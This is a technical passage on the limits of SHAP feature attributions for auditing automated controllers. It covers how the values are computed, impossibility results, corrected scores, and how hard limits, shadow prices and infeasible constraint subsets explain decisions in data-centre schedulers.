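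They conclude that the choice of method depends on the question, and support each method with an experiment. For the marginal method, they trained a model to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in their model the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change produced by resetting an input. For the conditional method, they took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit among genes that vary together, rather than concentrating it on the few that the model happened to use.

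An auditor of a controller is in the same position as the loan applicant, not the biologist. A single-reference or marginal value suits the auditor better because the faithfulness test concerns the process that produced the decision. A conditional value fails that test on the sensors. But the auditor should also ask which combinations of inputs the software tried and whether the equipment could ever produce them.

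### Computing the values

A model with *n* inputs has 2ⁿ coalitions, so a controller with twenty inputs has 1,048,576. For each coalition, the marginal method runs the model once for every past case in the reference. With 100 cases, explaining one decision takes about 105 million runs.

Most software therefore uses a random sample. One approach draws random orders and averages the marginal contributions. In the parliament example, an estimate from 100 orders typically misses the true value of 1/3 by about 0.05, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. Although the three parties have equal values, a sampled ranking will nearly always put one of them first, and a second run may well put a different one first. A ranking of inputs with similar SHAP values can be unstable for the same reason.

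Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead. It runs the model on each and fits a linear regression to the results, giving the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With those weights, the coefficients approach the SHAP values as the sample grows. Chen, Covert and colleagues compared such estimators on tree models, for which they could compute exact SHAP values. A form of KernelSHAP that pairs each coalition with its complement converged fastest with 10 and with 79 inputs. With 280 inputs, methods that concentrate their samples on the inputs whose contributions vary most did better.

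Other algorithms exploit the structure of a particular kind of model. TreeSHAP, for models made of decision trees, has two versions. The interventional version computes single-reference and marginal values exactly. The path-dependent version approximates conditional values from the share of training cases that went down each branch. Neither uses random numbers, but they compute different values, so a log entry with only the name "TreeSHAP" is ambiguous.

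For neural networks, DeepSHAP applies Shapley's formula layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the resulting values can depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, each 1 in the current case and 0 in the reference. DeepSHAP assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies the first two inputs first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies the last two first. Two controllers that behave identically for every possible input could therefore get different explanations.

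Better programming will not remove the need for approximation. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that when inputs are independent, exact SHAP values are as hard to compute as the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units, computing it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, and with every known algorithm the work can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Logistic regression is hard only if the output is a probability. If the engineer explains the log-odds instead, a rescaled form of the same prediction, the model is linear and the shortcut applies.

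*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended these results to the other versions. Single-reference and marginal values are feasible to compute for linear regression, decision trees and groups of trees that output a number, but conditional values for the same models generally become hard to compute once the inputs depend on one another. For neural networks and groups of trees that vote on a category, even the single-reference version is hard. The proof for neural networks uses a known hard problem, which is deciding whether a party's votes can ever make a difference in a parliament with many parties. Marzouk and colleagues build a network that imitates the vote, so a fast way to compute its SHAP values would also solve that problem.

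These results concern the worst case as the number of inputs grows. A controller with eight inputs has only 256 coalitions, so with a single reference its operator can evaluate them all.

### What an operator must store

Each of these choices can change the numbers. For someone else to reproduce a SHAP value, the operator has to store:

- the exact version of the control policy, and which of its outputs the SHAP values explain (a number of servers, a probability or log-odds);
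- the input values as they entered the control policy, with their coding and any grouping of several inputs into one player;
- the reference itself, meaning the fixed input or the actual past cases, and how the operator chose them;
- the meaning of "unknown": single reference, marginal or conditional;
- for conditional values, the extra model or the definition of a near match that the software used to estimate them;
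- the algorithm, its software version and settings and, if it samples, the number of samples and the random seed;
- the output at the reference, the SHAP values and an estimate of their sampling error.

If only the SHAP values survive, an auditor may check whether they add up to the output minus the output at the reference. This check catches a wrong reference or a missing input but not a poor estimate. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP guarantees the correct sum no matter how few coalitions it samples, and that with some other methods engineers force the correct sum by spreading the discrepancy evenly over all the inputs.

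## What may be inferred from a SHAP value

Even if an operator has stored everything on that list and the SHAP values in the log are exact, the conclusions an auditor would usually draw from them rest on three unsound premises. None follows from the definition of a SHAP value, and small examples contradict each one. The first is that an input with a large value mattered to the decision, and the second is that an input with a value of zero did not. The third is that a positive value means the output rises when the input rises, so an operator who wanted fewer servers should have lowered that input.

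The last two premises fail even when a control policy has only one input. Let *x* be the temperature of a room relative to normal, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with every value in that range equally common. Because a single input can join in only one order, its SHAP value is today's output minus the average output:

φ = *f*(*x*) − E[ *f*(*X*) ]

Suppose the control policy is *f*(*x*) = *x*, so that cooling moves above or below its usual level exactly as the temperature does. The average output is 0. When the room is at its normal temperature, the output is also 0, so the SHAP value for temperature is 0. An auditor would be wrong to conclude that temperature played no part, because it is the only input the controller uses. If *x* had been 0.1 higher, the output would have been 0.1 higher.

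Now suppose that *f*(*x*) = 1 − |*x*|, which peaks at the normal temperature and falls on both sides. The average output is 0.5. At *x* = 0.25 the output is 0.75, so the SHAP value is +0.25, but raising *x* to 0.35 lowers the output to 0.65. The sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction for half of all temperatures. The sign is no more reliable for the simpler policy, whose SHAP value at *x* = −0.5 is −0.5 although raising *x* raises the output.

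In each case the SHAP value compares today's output with the average output, but the auditor wants to compare it with the output for a slightly different input.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for many kinds of model, no way of reading the numbers reliably avoids these mistakes. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom, and linearity is also one of his axioms. Marginal SHAP values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained.

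The theorem treats the auditor's reading as a test that takes in the attributions and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the output rises when the input rises a little. The test's sensitivity is its chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is its chance of answering no when the truth is no. Both refer to the least favourable model for which that answer is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers yes at random 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing at any other rate also gives a total of 1. According to the theorem, no test that relies on the attributions can guarantee more than this:

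sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The result requires two assumptions. First, the models under consideration must be varied enough that one can change a model's behaviour far from the case without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the question must concern a neighbourhood of the case small enough that the reference also includes inputs outside it.

The proof constructs pairs of models that behave in opposite ways near the case but have identical attributions. The policy that peaks at the normal temperature already has such a partner, *g*(*x*) = *x* + 0.5:

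| Control policy | Output at *x* = 0.25 | Average output | SHAP value | Effect of raising *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − \|*x*\| | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | output falls |
| *x* + 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | +0.25 | output rises |

Any test that uses only the output and the SHAP value must answer yes with the same probability *p* for both policies. It is therefore correct for the second policy with probability *p* and for the first with probability 1 − *p*, which sum to 1. The same construction applies much more generally, because one can keep a model's behavior near the case and adjust it elsewhere until its average output produces the desired attribution. With several inputs, one can build the rival models as sums of one-input functions and, by linearity, apply the argument to each function separately.

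The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist, but a trained cooling controller may not be one of them. It limits what a test can guarantee, but doesn't establish how often inferences from SHAP values are wrong in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the attribution methods on trained neural networks, using them for recourse (finding changes to the input that would improve the outcome) and for spotting spurious features (inputs the model should not depend on). SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as guessing. This weakens the reply about worst cases, although the networks they tested are only a rough guide to a controller that runs a cooling plant.

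The comparison included two methods that the theorem does not cover, because their numbers need not add up to the difference in output. These were the plain gradient, which is the model's slope at the case itself, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for nearby inputs. A gradient gives the right direction for a very small change, but an auditor may ask about a larger one. For the policy 1 − |*x*| at *x* = −0.05, the slope is +1, yet raising *x* by 0.25 lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.8.

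Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question exactly before choosing a method. They found that once the question is defined, running the model repeatedly on changed inputs can beat many of the more complex methods.

### Inputs that could not have changed the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to challenge the premise that a large SHAP value shows an input mattered. Their definition of relevance doesn't use averages. They look for sets of inputs that guarantee the output, that is, sets whose current values keep the output the same whatever values the other inputs take. Such a set is an abductive explanation if no input can be removed without losing the guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

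One of their examples is a formula with three yes-or-no inputs, which could describe a fan with a selector switch and two temperature sensors. The fan follows the main sensor when the switch is at 1 and the backup when it is at 0. If the switch is at 1, the main sensor reads cold and the backup reads hot, the fan is off. The switch position and the main reading together guarantee this, and no single input does. The backup reading is therefore irrelevant.

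If every combination of inputs is equally likely, the exact Shapley values are −1/4 for the switch, −3/8 for the main sensor and +1/8 for the backup. They add up to −1/2, the difference between today's output of 0 and the average of 1/2. The backup has a nonzero value even though it did not control the fan today, because some of the coalitions in the formula leave the switch position unknown, and the backup might then control the fan.

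Ranking inputs by Shapley value can even put an irrelevant one first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a decision tree with four yes-or-no inputs, where changing any one of three inputs reverses the decision. The fourth is irrelevant, but it has the largest absolute Shapley value. An engineer who investigated the inputs in that order would start with the irrelevant one.

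The opposite failure also occurs. In an example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, a model has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model's two inputs are both 1, and the second makes no difference to the output as long as the first stays at 1. The first input can still have a SHAP value of 0 while the second has 1/4. Learning the first input before the second raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, while learning it afterwards lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel when SHAP averages them, so an input can have a SHAP value of 0 even when it determines the output.

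These problems appear in exact calculations, so better sampling cannot fix them. Sampling adds a separate problem. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values, the two almost never ranked the inputs in the same order.

A defender of SHAP can answer that Shapley values are not meant to measure relevance. The backup sensor's 1/8 correctly measures how much its reading shifts the expected output, averaged over which other inputs are already known. The logical definition of relevance can also leave out useful information. If someone had turned the switch to the backup, the fan would have started because the backup read hot. An investigator who wants to know whether the switch was in the wrong position needs that reading, although it is formally irrelevant. Still, an auditor who writes that an input "mattered to the decision" usually means something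 close to relevance, which the SHAP value does not establish.

It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such failures exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, and leaves how common these functions are for later research. Huang and Marques-Silva call the failures "not at all uncommon" in the functions they examined, but those functions were small and abstract, so we can't infer from them how often the ranking for a real power controller will be wrong.

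### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the function *v* that goes into it, which they consider the source of the problem. Their *v*(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee today's output and 0 otherwise, rather than the average output. For a numerical output, the operator first sets how large a difference counts as a change. In the example with two inputs, the first now scores 1 and the second 0. In the fan example, the switch and the main sensor score 1/2 each and the backup scores 0. They prove that an input's corrected score is zero exactly when the input is irrelevant.

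This repairs the first two premises but not the third. The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also take a lot of computation, except when the model is small enough to list its output for every combination of inputs in a table. Even for certain restricted logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP values can be computed quickly, the corrected scores are NP-hard to compute, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

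The same paper offers a compromise that takes less computation. It runs the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model that outputs 1 if the decision is the same as today's and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried this on six small decision trees with 112 possible cases in total, counting a mismatch whenever an irrelevant input received a larger absolute value than a relevant one. Ordinary SHAP produced 43 mismatches and the modified version none. That is encouraging, but the trees came from earlier work that had collected examples of SHAP's failures, and the researchers acknowledge that the compromise can still mislead. A follow-up, *The Explanation Game* (2025), implements the fully corrected scores and repeats that the flaws come solely from the choice of *v*.

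With the correction, an auditor may find two logs that both contain "Shapley values" for the same decision but differ on which inputs had any importance. This can happen because one set is computed from average outputs and the other from whether inputs guarantee the output.

### Shares and what-if answers

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), by Kumar and colleagues, predates this dispute and raises a broader objection. It argues that dividing a payout among players is the wrong model for the questions people want an explanation to answer. The mathematical part of the argument is that Shapley's formula introduces properties that may not match what we expect from an explanation. The paper also compares SHAP-style explanations with established accounts of what people want when they ask why, and concludes that the explanations fall short.

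Subtracting a condition's SHAP value doesn't always show what the controller would have proposed without that condition. In a variant of the server example, the controller runs 10 servers on a quiet day and adds 6 only when a surge and a backlog occur together. When both occur, it proposes 16, and each condition gets a SHAP value of 3 relative to the quiet day. The equal split is fair because neither condition adds servers alone. But someone who subtracts 3 to estimate the proposal without the surge gets 13, which the controller never proposes, instead of the correct 10. The explanation fails the test of correct what-if answers even though its SHAP values are correct.

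Kumar and colleagues allow an exception for narrow settings in which the values have a clear interpretation. Stating the contrast precisely can provide such an interpretation. "Compared with the quiet day, the surge and the backlog together added six servers" is true because the values must add up to the difference between those two situations. However, the auditor cannot assign three servers to the surge and treat them as its separate effect. In the original formula, 10 + 4*s* + 2*b*, the conditions do not interact, so the separate values of 4 and 2 are also correct what-if answers for the proposed action.

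An attribution may describe the model well and still not show a person how to change the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested explanations on a set of credit applications and counted how many named at least one input that the applicant could change to get a different decision. For a logistic regression model, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of the LIME explanations named none. Unlike the wrong signs above, these failures occur because the methods ignore limits on what people can change. A version of SHAP that considers those limits raised the share of explanations that named such an input only from 22.7 to 29.7 per cent.

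Outdoor temperature may well have the largest SHAP value in a cooling decision. That can be useful to know, but the operator cannot control the weather, and an auditor cannot tell from the SHAP value which of the operator's settings would have prevented a fault.

### What simple models allow

The inference from a SHAP value is sound if the auditor already knows enough about the model. For a linear model, the auditor can reverse Lundberg and Lee's shortcut and recover the weight by dividing a marginal SHAP value by the difference between today's input and its average, provided that the difference is not zero. In the table above, an auditor who knows that the policy is linear can rule out the one with a peak, calculate a slope of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, and correctly conclude that raising *x* raises the output.

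Additive models allow a similar calculation. In these models, each input passes through its own function, which may be curved, and the output is the sum of the results:

*f*(*x*) = *c* + *g*₁(*x*₁) + *g*₂(*x*₂) + … + *g*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The marginal SHAP value of input *j* is then *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − E[ *g*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ) ]. One value does not give the direction, as the policy with the peak shows. But the average is the same in every case, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one SHAP value of the input from another. For that policy, the SHAP value is 0.25 at *x* = 0.25 and 0 at *x* = 0.5, so moving from the first temperature to the second lowers the output by 0.25, which matches the policy's actual change. The operator needs to supply two values computed with the same reference, and some assurance that the inputs do not interact.

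Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use this dependence on prior knowledge to define an informative explanation. They begin with all the models the auditor considers possible and keep those that give the observed output. They then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step lowers the set's complexity, which measures how well its models can fit random labels, and not if it merely rules out a few models.

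By this standard, marginal SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees in general, even if the software computes them exactly. A tree with enough branches can match the reported values and still give almost any output for other inputs. SHAP values become informative when the auditor knows that the tree is shallow, meaning that it tests only a few conditions before reaching an output. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are least informative for the models people most want explained, such as deep neural networks and large collections of trees.

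The result concerns what an auditor, who needs a guarantee, can deduce from a SHAP value. It does not show that every SHAP value for a complex controller is misleading. An engineer who can test a hint by making the repair may still find large values useful.

Günther and colleagues suggest two remedies. A developer could disclose that the model is simple, or that its output changes only gradually, so that the explanation rules out more alternatives. Or the developer could supply an explanation that holds throughout a region around the case. Either would help with a cooling controller, but the auditor would also have to verify the disclosure. If the operator merely asserts that the control policy is additive, the explanation fails the test of independent checking.

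### Explanations chosen by the audited party

Widely used explanation algorithms tend to disagree about the same decision, a finding for which Günther and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Krishna et al. and Bordt et al. For example, the policy 1 − |*x*| gives three different values at *x* = 0.25, all of them correct because each is based on a different comparison. The marginal SHAP value is +0.25, which is the difference between today's output and the average output. With the normal temperature as a single reference, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give −0.25, the difference between today's output and the output at that temperature. The gradient is −1, the rate at which the output changes when *x* changes by a tiny amount.

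Retraining can create disagreement even when the operator uses only one method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a computer-checked proof that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of inputs in order. For example, with the two temperature sensors that always agree, one training run may produce a control policy that reads sensor A, and the next a policy that reads sensor B. A ranking that is faithful to each policy must change between runs, while one that treats the sensors as equal is stable but not complete. An auditor who sees the ranking change after an update therefore can't infer that the cooling behaves differently.

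A disagreement between explanations gives an engineer a reason to investigate further, but it is more serious when the person who chooses the explanation has something to lose. Bordt et al. argue that explanations cannot settle a dispute if an interested party selects them, because the data and the model allow several defensible explanations. Suppose a customer claims that a controller cut cooling because it gave too much weight to electricity prices. The operator can try several methods and references, and submit the explanation in which price has a small value. Changing only the reference can be enough to produce such an explanation. Every number in it may be correct, and the customer cannot tell from the submission what the alternatives were.

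Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that bad explanations are hard to detect in hindsight, so an auditor should not count on catching one from the log.

The auditor can limit the operator's freedom by fixing the question, the method and the reference before anyone computes a value, and preferably before the disputed decision is made. This could be done in a contract or an audit plan. It would stop the operator from choosing them to get a favourable answer, but the SHAP value would still be a comparison with the average and would not show what the controller would have done under different conditions. To find that out, the auditor needs access to the control policy, so that she can change the temperature or the price and see what the controller proposes.

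## Decisions bounded by hard limits

An auditor with that access who checks only the proposal can still miss what determined the outcome. In the server example, the controller proposes 16 servers today whether or not there is a power cap, and the cap then cuts the number to 12. Other controllers apply the limit earlier. Some learn it in training, and others select only from actions that satisfy it. An engineer who wants SHAP values has to know where the limit is applied, because that determines which number the values can explain and what they will leave out.

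### Where a rule enters

The loosest method adds a penalty to the objective, the quantity that the controller tries to make as small as possible. Suppose that 10 + 4*s* + 2*b* is the number of servers that demand calls for, and that running fewer costs half the square of the shortfall. The designer adds a penalty of β for every server above 12. Today the controller chooses the *x* that minimises

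½(16 − *x*)² + β × max(0, *x* − 12)

With β at 1, the system runs 15 servers, because a sixteenth would save only half a unit of cost and add a whole unit of penalty. Nothing checks the proposed action, so it is executed unchanged and SHAP has only one number to explain. SHAP attributes three of the five extra servers, compared with the quiet day, to the surge and two to the backlog. This attribution is correct, but it doesn't show that the cluster is three servers over its cap.

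*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026) rejects penalties for legal limits because the software may break a limit whenever it gains enough elsewhere. It says that only impractically large weights would guarantee compliance. A weight of 4 is enough to keep the cluster at 12 servers today, so that claim is a little strong. But a day that called for 20 servers would need about twice that weight, and the designer cannot know the highest demand in advance.

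Reinforcement learning has its own version of the penalty. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces a reward and also one or more costs, such as the time a job waited. Training looks for the control policy with the highest return among those whose expected costs stay within set thresholds. The software does this by subtracting a multiple of any excess from the reward. With reward *r*, cost *c* and threshold τ, the adjusted reward is

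*r* − λ × max(0, *c* − τ)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the software adjusts as it learns. After each batch of experience it adds η × (average of *c* − τ) to λ, where η is a small step size, and never lets λ fall below zero. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. If jobs wait five seconds too long on average, λ rises to 0.5. If they then wait three seconds less than the threshold, it falls to 0.2.

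Ma, Nguyen and colleagues train a scheduler this way in *Energy-Aware Distributed Data-Center GPU Scheduling via Constrained Hybrid SAC with Adaptive Frequency*. It sends each AI training job to one of eight simulated data centres and decides how many graphics processors (GPUs) the job gets, subject to limits on average delay and on queue length. The trained network receives queue lengths, free GPUs and clock frequencies, but not the thresholds or the multipliers. If an engineer applied SHAP to the network's proposal, the values might well credit a long queue at one site, but they could not show whether the scheduler sent the job elsewhere to save energy or to meet the limit on delay.

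The same scheduler enforces hard limits with a mask, a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each option. Before choosing, the software sets the probability of every option marked 0 to zero. This excludes sites that lack free GPUs or are under maintenance. Suppose the network would choose sites A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and A is under maintenance. After the mask, B has 0.75 and C has 0.25. SHAP values for the scores before the mask explain a preference for A, which the scheduler could not choose. SHAP values for the probabilities after the mask must account for B's rise from 0.3 to 0.75, although no input about B changed. None of that rise can be credited to the maintenance list unless the list is an input. Free GPUs are an input, but their share of the credit depends on whether the SHAP software recomputes the mask for each coalition or reuses the one from the actual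 decision.

*Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers via Dual-agent Constrained Semi-MDP Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ye and Strbac) describes a scheduler that enforces server capacity and task deadlines in different ways. One network picks a task and a second assigns it to a server, choosing only among servers with enough room, so the capacity rule holds at every step. The paper's formula for this rule selects the servers that are too full, apparently because of a misprinted inequality, so an auditor would need the code. For deadlines, another network estimates future lateness, and the software uses this estimate to weight the choice of task. The network that estimates energy cost also receives each task's deadline, so SHAP on that network could credit a deadline, but it would miss the separate weighting by lateness. On workload records from Alibaba, deadline violations settled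 at 0.18, within the tolerance of 0.25, compared with 1.11 without the safety mechanisms. This does not guarantee that any particular task will meet its deadline.

A projection acts after the proposal and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, as the power cap does when it turns 16 into 12. A shield can also act after the proposal, and may block the action or substitute a safe one. The simulation in Cruzes's design works like a shield. If a plan would overheat a site, the software adds a constraint that excludes it, and the solver tries again. If time runs out, the workloads stay where they are and an operator gets an alert. SHAP applied to the rejected proposal would explain a plan that nobody carried out.

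Cruzes puts most of his rules into the solver itself as hard constraints, which is policy-constrained optimisation in the strict sense. The solver decides where each workload runs and how its traffic travels, and it minimises a weighted sum of carbon emissions and water use. If the carbon intensity of a site's electricity exceeds a ceiling, the software removes the site before the solver starts. The water permit instead limits a site's total:

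litres per kilowatt-hour × total power of the workloads at the site ≤ permitted litres per hour

At 2 litres per kilowatt-hour, a site with a permit for 1,000 litres an hour can carry 500 kilowatts. It can run a 300-kilowatt workload or a 250-kilowatt one, but not both at the same time. The proposed action already respects the permit, so its SHAP values also explain the executed action unless the simulation rejects the proposal. The permit gets no attribution unless someone makes it an input. Computing the values can also be difficult because a coalition that combines today's workloads with reference values for every other input may leave no allowed placement. The solver then returns no result, and the operator has to make up a value for that coalition before applying the Shapley formula.

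### SHAP values for the capped cluster

In the server example, the executed action is 10 servers if neither condition is known and 12 if either or both are. Whichever condition is added first contributes 2 servers and the other contributes none, so averaging over both orders gives each condition a SHAP value of 1.

| Action explained | Surge | Backlog | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed (16 servers) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
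| Executed (12 servers) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both rows are correct, but the first includes four servers that never ran. The second doesn't show that the surge required twice as many servers as the backlog, and a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the cluster would have run 11 servers without the surge, when it would still have run 12. Neither row assigns any contribution to the cap, because the cap is not an input. Yet of the three, only the cap could have changed the number of servers by itself. Removing either the surge or the backlog leaves 12 servers, while raising the cap to 13 gives 13.

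A defender of SHAP can reply that the cap should be a third input, alongside the surge and the backlog. Its value today is 12, and the engineer picks a reference cap to stand for "unknown". With a reference of 20, the effect of lowering the cap to 12 depends on the order in which the three inputs are added. It changes nothing in the two orders where the cap comes first, or in the one where it follows only the backlog. It cuts the result from 14 to 12 when the cap follows only the surge, and from 16 to 12 in the two orders where the cap comes last. The cap's SHAP value is the average over all six orders, (0 + 0 + 0 − 2 − 4 − 4) / 6 = −5/3.

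| Reference cap | Surge | Backlog | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7/3 | 4/3 | −5/3 |
| 13 | 3/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +4/3 |

This is an improvement because it makes the rule visible, but the size and sign of the rule's share depend on which other rule the engineer compares it with. Compared with a cap of 10, today's cap raises the number of servers. An operator who wants the rule to look unimportant can present it as a slight tightening of a 13-server limit. The cap actually removed four servers, but no row contains −4.

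The cap can also have a nonzero SHAP value on a day when it changed nothing, so a nonzero value doesn't establish that a rule was binding. For example, if there is a backlog but no surge, the controller proposes 12 servers and 12 run. If the reference is a day with a surge, no backlog and a cap of 20, the cap's SHAP value is −4/3, because some coalitions still include the surge from the reference day.

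One reference, the same surge and backlog with no cap, does give the right answer for today. Only the cap then differs, so its SHAP value is 12 − 16 = −4. But this is the executed action minus the proposed action, which anyone with both numbers can calculate without SHAP.

Making every constraint a player would also take a great deal of work in a real system, because someone would have to come up with an alternative to each one. In the largest test case in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (Fritz and Bukhsh, 2025), 69 generating units are scheduled over a day under 12,057 constraints.

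### Slack and shadow prices

Optimisation theory describes the effect of a limit more directly. Slack is the distance between an action and the limit. The cap has a slack of 2 servers on a quiet day and none today. A shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the limit loosens. It equals a Lagrange multiplier, but here the solver finds the multiplier for a single decision. Both quantities appear in the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a best solution under limits. If demand calls for *T* servers and the cost is ½(*T* − *x*)², the conditions for the cap are:

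- *x* ≤ 12, so the action is allowed;
- λ ≥ 0, since loosening a limit cannot make the best cost worse;
- λ × (12 − *x*) = 0, so a limit with slack has a price of zero;
- *x* − *T* + λ = 0, so at the solution λ equals the rate at which more servers would lower the cost.

| Day | Demand calls for | Cluster runs | Slack | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Backlog only | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
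| Surge only | 14 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 16 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

On the day with only a backlog, the cluster reaches the cap, but the cap changes nothing. Engineers often call any limit without slack "binding", so an auditor should check which sense a report uses. Here the shadow price, measured in cost per server, distinguishes a limit that reduced the number of servers from one that the cluster merely reached. Raising the cap to 13 today lowers the cost from 8 to 4.5. This drop of 3.5 is slightly less than the shadow price of 4 because the price falls as the shortfall shrinks.

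An auditor can check these figures by hand: 12 − 16 + 4 = 0, and the other conditions hold too. If the problem is convex (roughly, a bowl-shaped cost and an allowed region with no gaps or dents), this check proves that no allowed action would have been better, so the auditor does not have to trust the solver. *Toward Transparent Optimization* (Danach, Aly and colleagues, 2025), a review of 112 studies on explanation in optimisation, counts certificates of this general kind among the methods that build explanation in, unlike SHAP, which engineers add afterwards. But the proof covers only the problem that the solver received, so the check would still pass if someone had typed 12 when the true limit was 14.

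The KKT conditions assume that decisions can vary smoothly, and as Fritz and Bukhsh point out, they are no longer valid when some decisions are whole numbers. Suppose each server draws one kilowatt and the cap is 12.4 kilowatts. The cluster runs 12 servers and leaves 0.4 kilowatts unused, but the cap still prevents it from running another. Raising the cap by 0.5 kilowatts changes nothing, while raising it by 0.6 adds a server. Cruzes's placements are also whole-number decisions, since a workload either runs at a site or doesn't. For large cases he suggests Lagrangian relaxation, which moves some constraints into the objective and solves the easier problem that remains. The minimum of the easier problem is a lower bound on the true minimum, but the difference, known as the duality gap, may not be zero. The multipliers then measure the effect of changing the limits in the easier problem, rather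 than in the original. An engineer could instead fix the placements and calculate multipliers only for the limits on network traffic, but those multipliers would not explain the placements.

Coinciding limits create another difficulty. Suppose the cooling system also allows only 12 servers. The last condition becomes *x* − *T* + λ₁ + λ₂ = 0, so the two multipliers must add up to 4, but they could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4. The solution is degenerate, and the solver returns one of the possible pairs. It may return a multiplier of 4 for the power cap even though raising that cap alone would gain nothing. The two limits together removed four servers, but lifting either one alone would still leave the cluster at 12.

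The multipliers that a scheduler learns in training are even weaker evidence. Ma and colleagues' scheduler has one multiplier for each limit, which the software adjusts using averages over many decisions. Suppose the threshold is 100 seconds, nine jobs wait 50 seconds and one waits 400. The average is 85, so the update lowers the multiplier, perhaps to zero, although one job waited four times as long as the threshold. The final value also depends on the step size and on when training stopped. It describes how hard the limit was to meet during training, not how much the limit constrained the decision under audit.

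### When the rules conflict

Shadow prices can be computed only when the problem has a solution. Suppose a contract requires at least 14 servers during a surge, but the power cap allows only 12. No number of servers satisfies both, so there are no shadow prices. A solver can instead report an irreducible infeasible subset, which is a set of constraints that can't all be met together but could be if any one of them were removed. Here the subset consists of the contract and the power cap.

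Cruzes designed his software to show the operator which limits conflict when no plan can meet them all. In one of his scenarios, summer water shortages rule out some sites, carbon ceilings rule out others, and the rest cannot take all the work. A controller that uses penalties would return the least bad plan and break a limit without reporting it. His scenarios are simulations, and he presents the comparisons between methods as directional only. But this difference in handling limits doesn't depend on the scenario, because a solver with hard constraints cannot return a plan that breaks them.

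Cruzes goes too far when he claims that the subset identifies the smallest relaxation that would make a plan possible again. Suppose a software licence also limits the cluster to 13 servers, so that the contract conflicts separately with the cap and with the licence. The solver may report only the conflict with the cap, and an operator who raises the cap to 14 will still have no allowed action. The report may also omit the carbon ceiling. Cruzes's software removes high-carbon sites before the solver starts, so unless it keeps the ceiling as a named constraint, the report may list only the limits at the remaining sites.

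The method also works when the original problem had a solution. To find out why the cluster did not run 16 servers, an engineer can add "at least 16 servers" as a temporary requirement. The problem becomes infeasible, and the subset contains that requirement and the power cap, which is the rule that ruled out 16 servers. This works for whole-number decisions too. If cooling also limits the cluster to 12 servers, the auditor should ask for every such subset, since the solver may otherwise return a subset with only one of the two rules. The method can't explain why the solver rejected an action that the rules allowed but that was too expensive.

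### Counterfactuals for optimal decisions

For those cases, researchers use counterfactual explanations. The engineer states what result she expected, and the software looks for the smallest change to the problem that would have made that result optimal. Fritz and Bukhsh developed their version for electricity grids. In Great Britain, the grid operator is under pressure to explain why it sometimes passes over a cheaper generator for a more expensive one.

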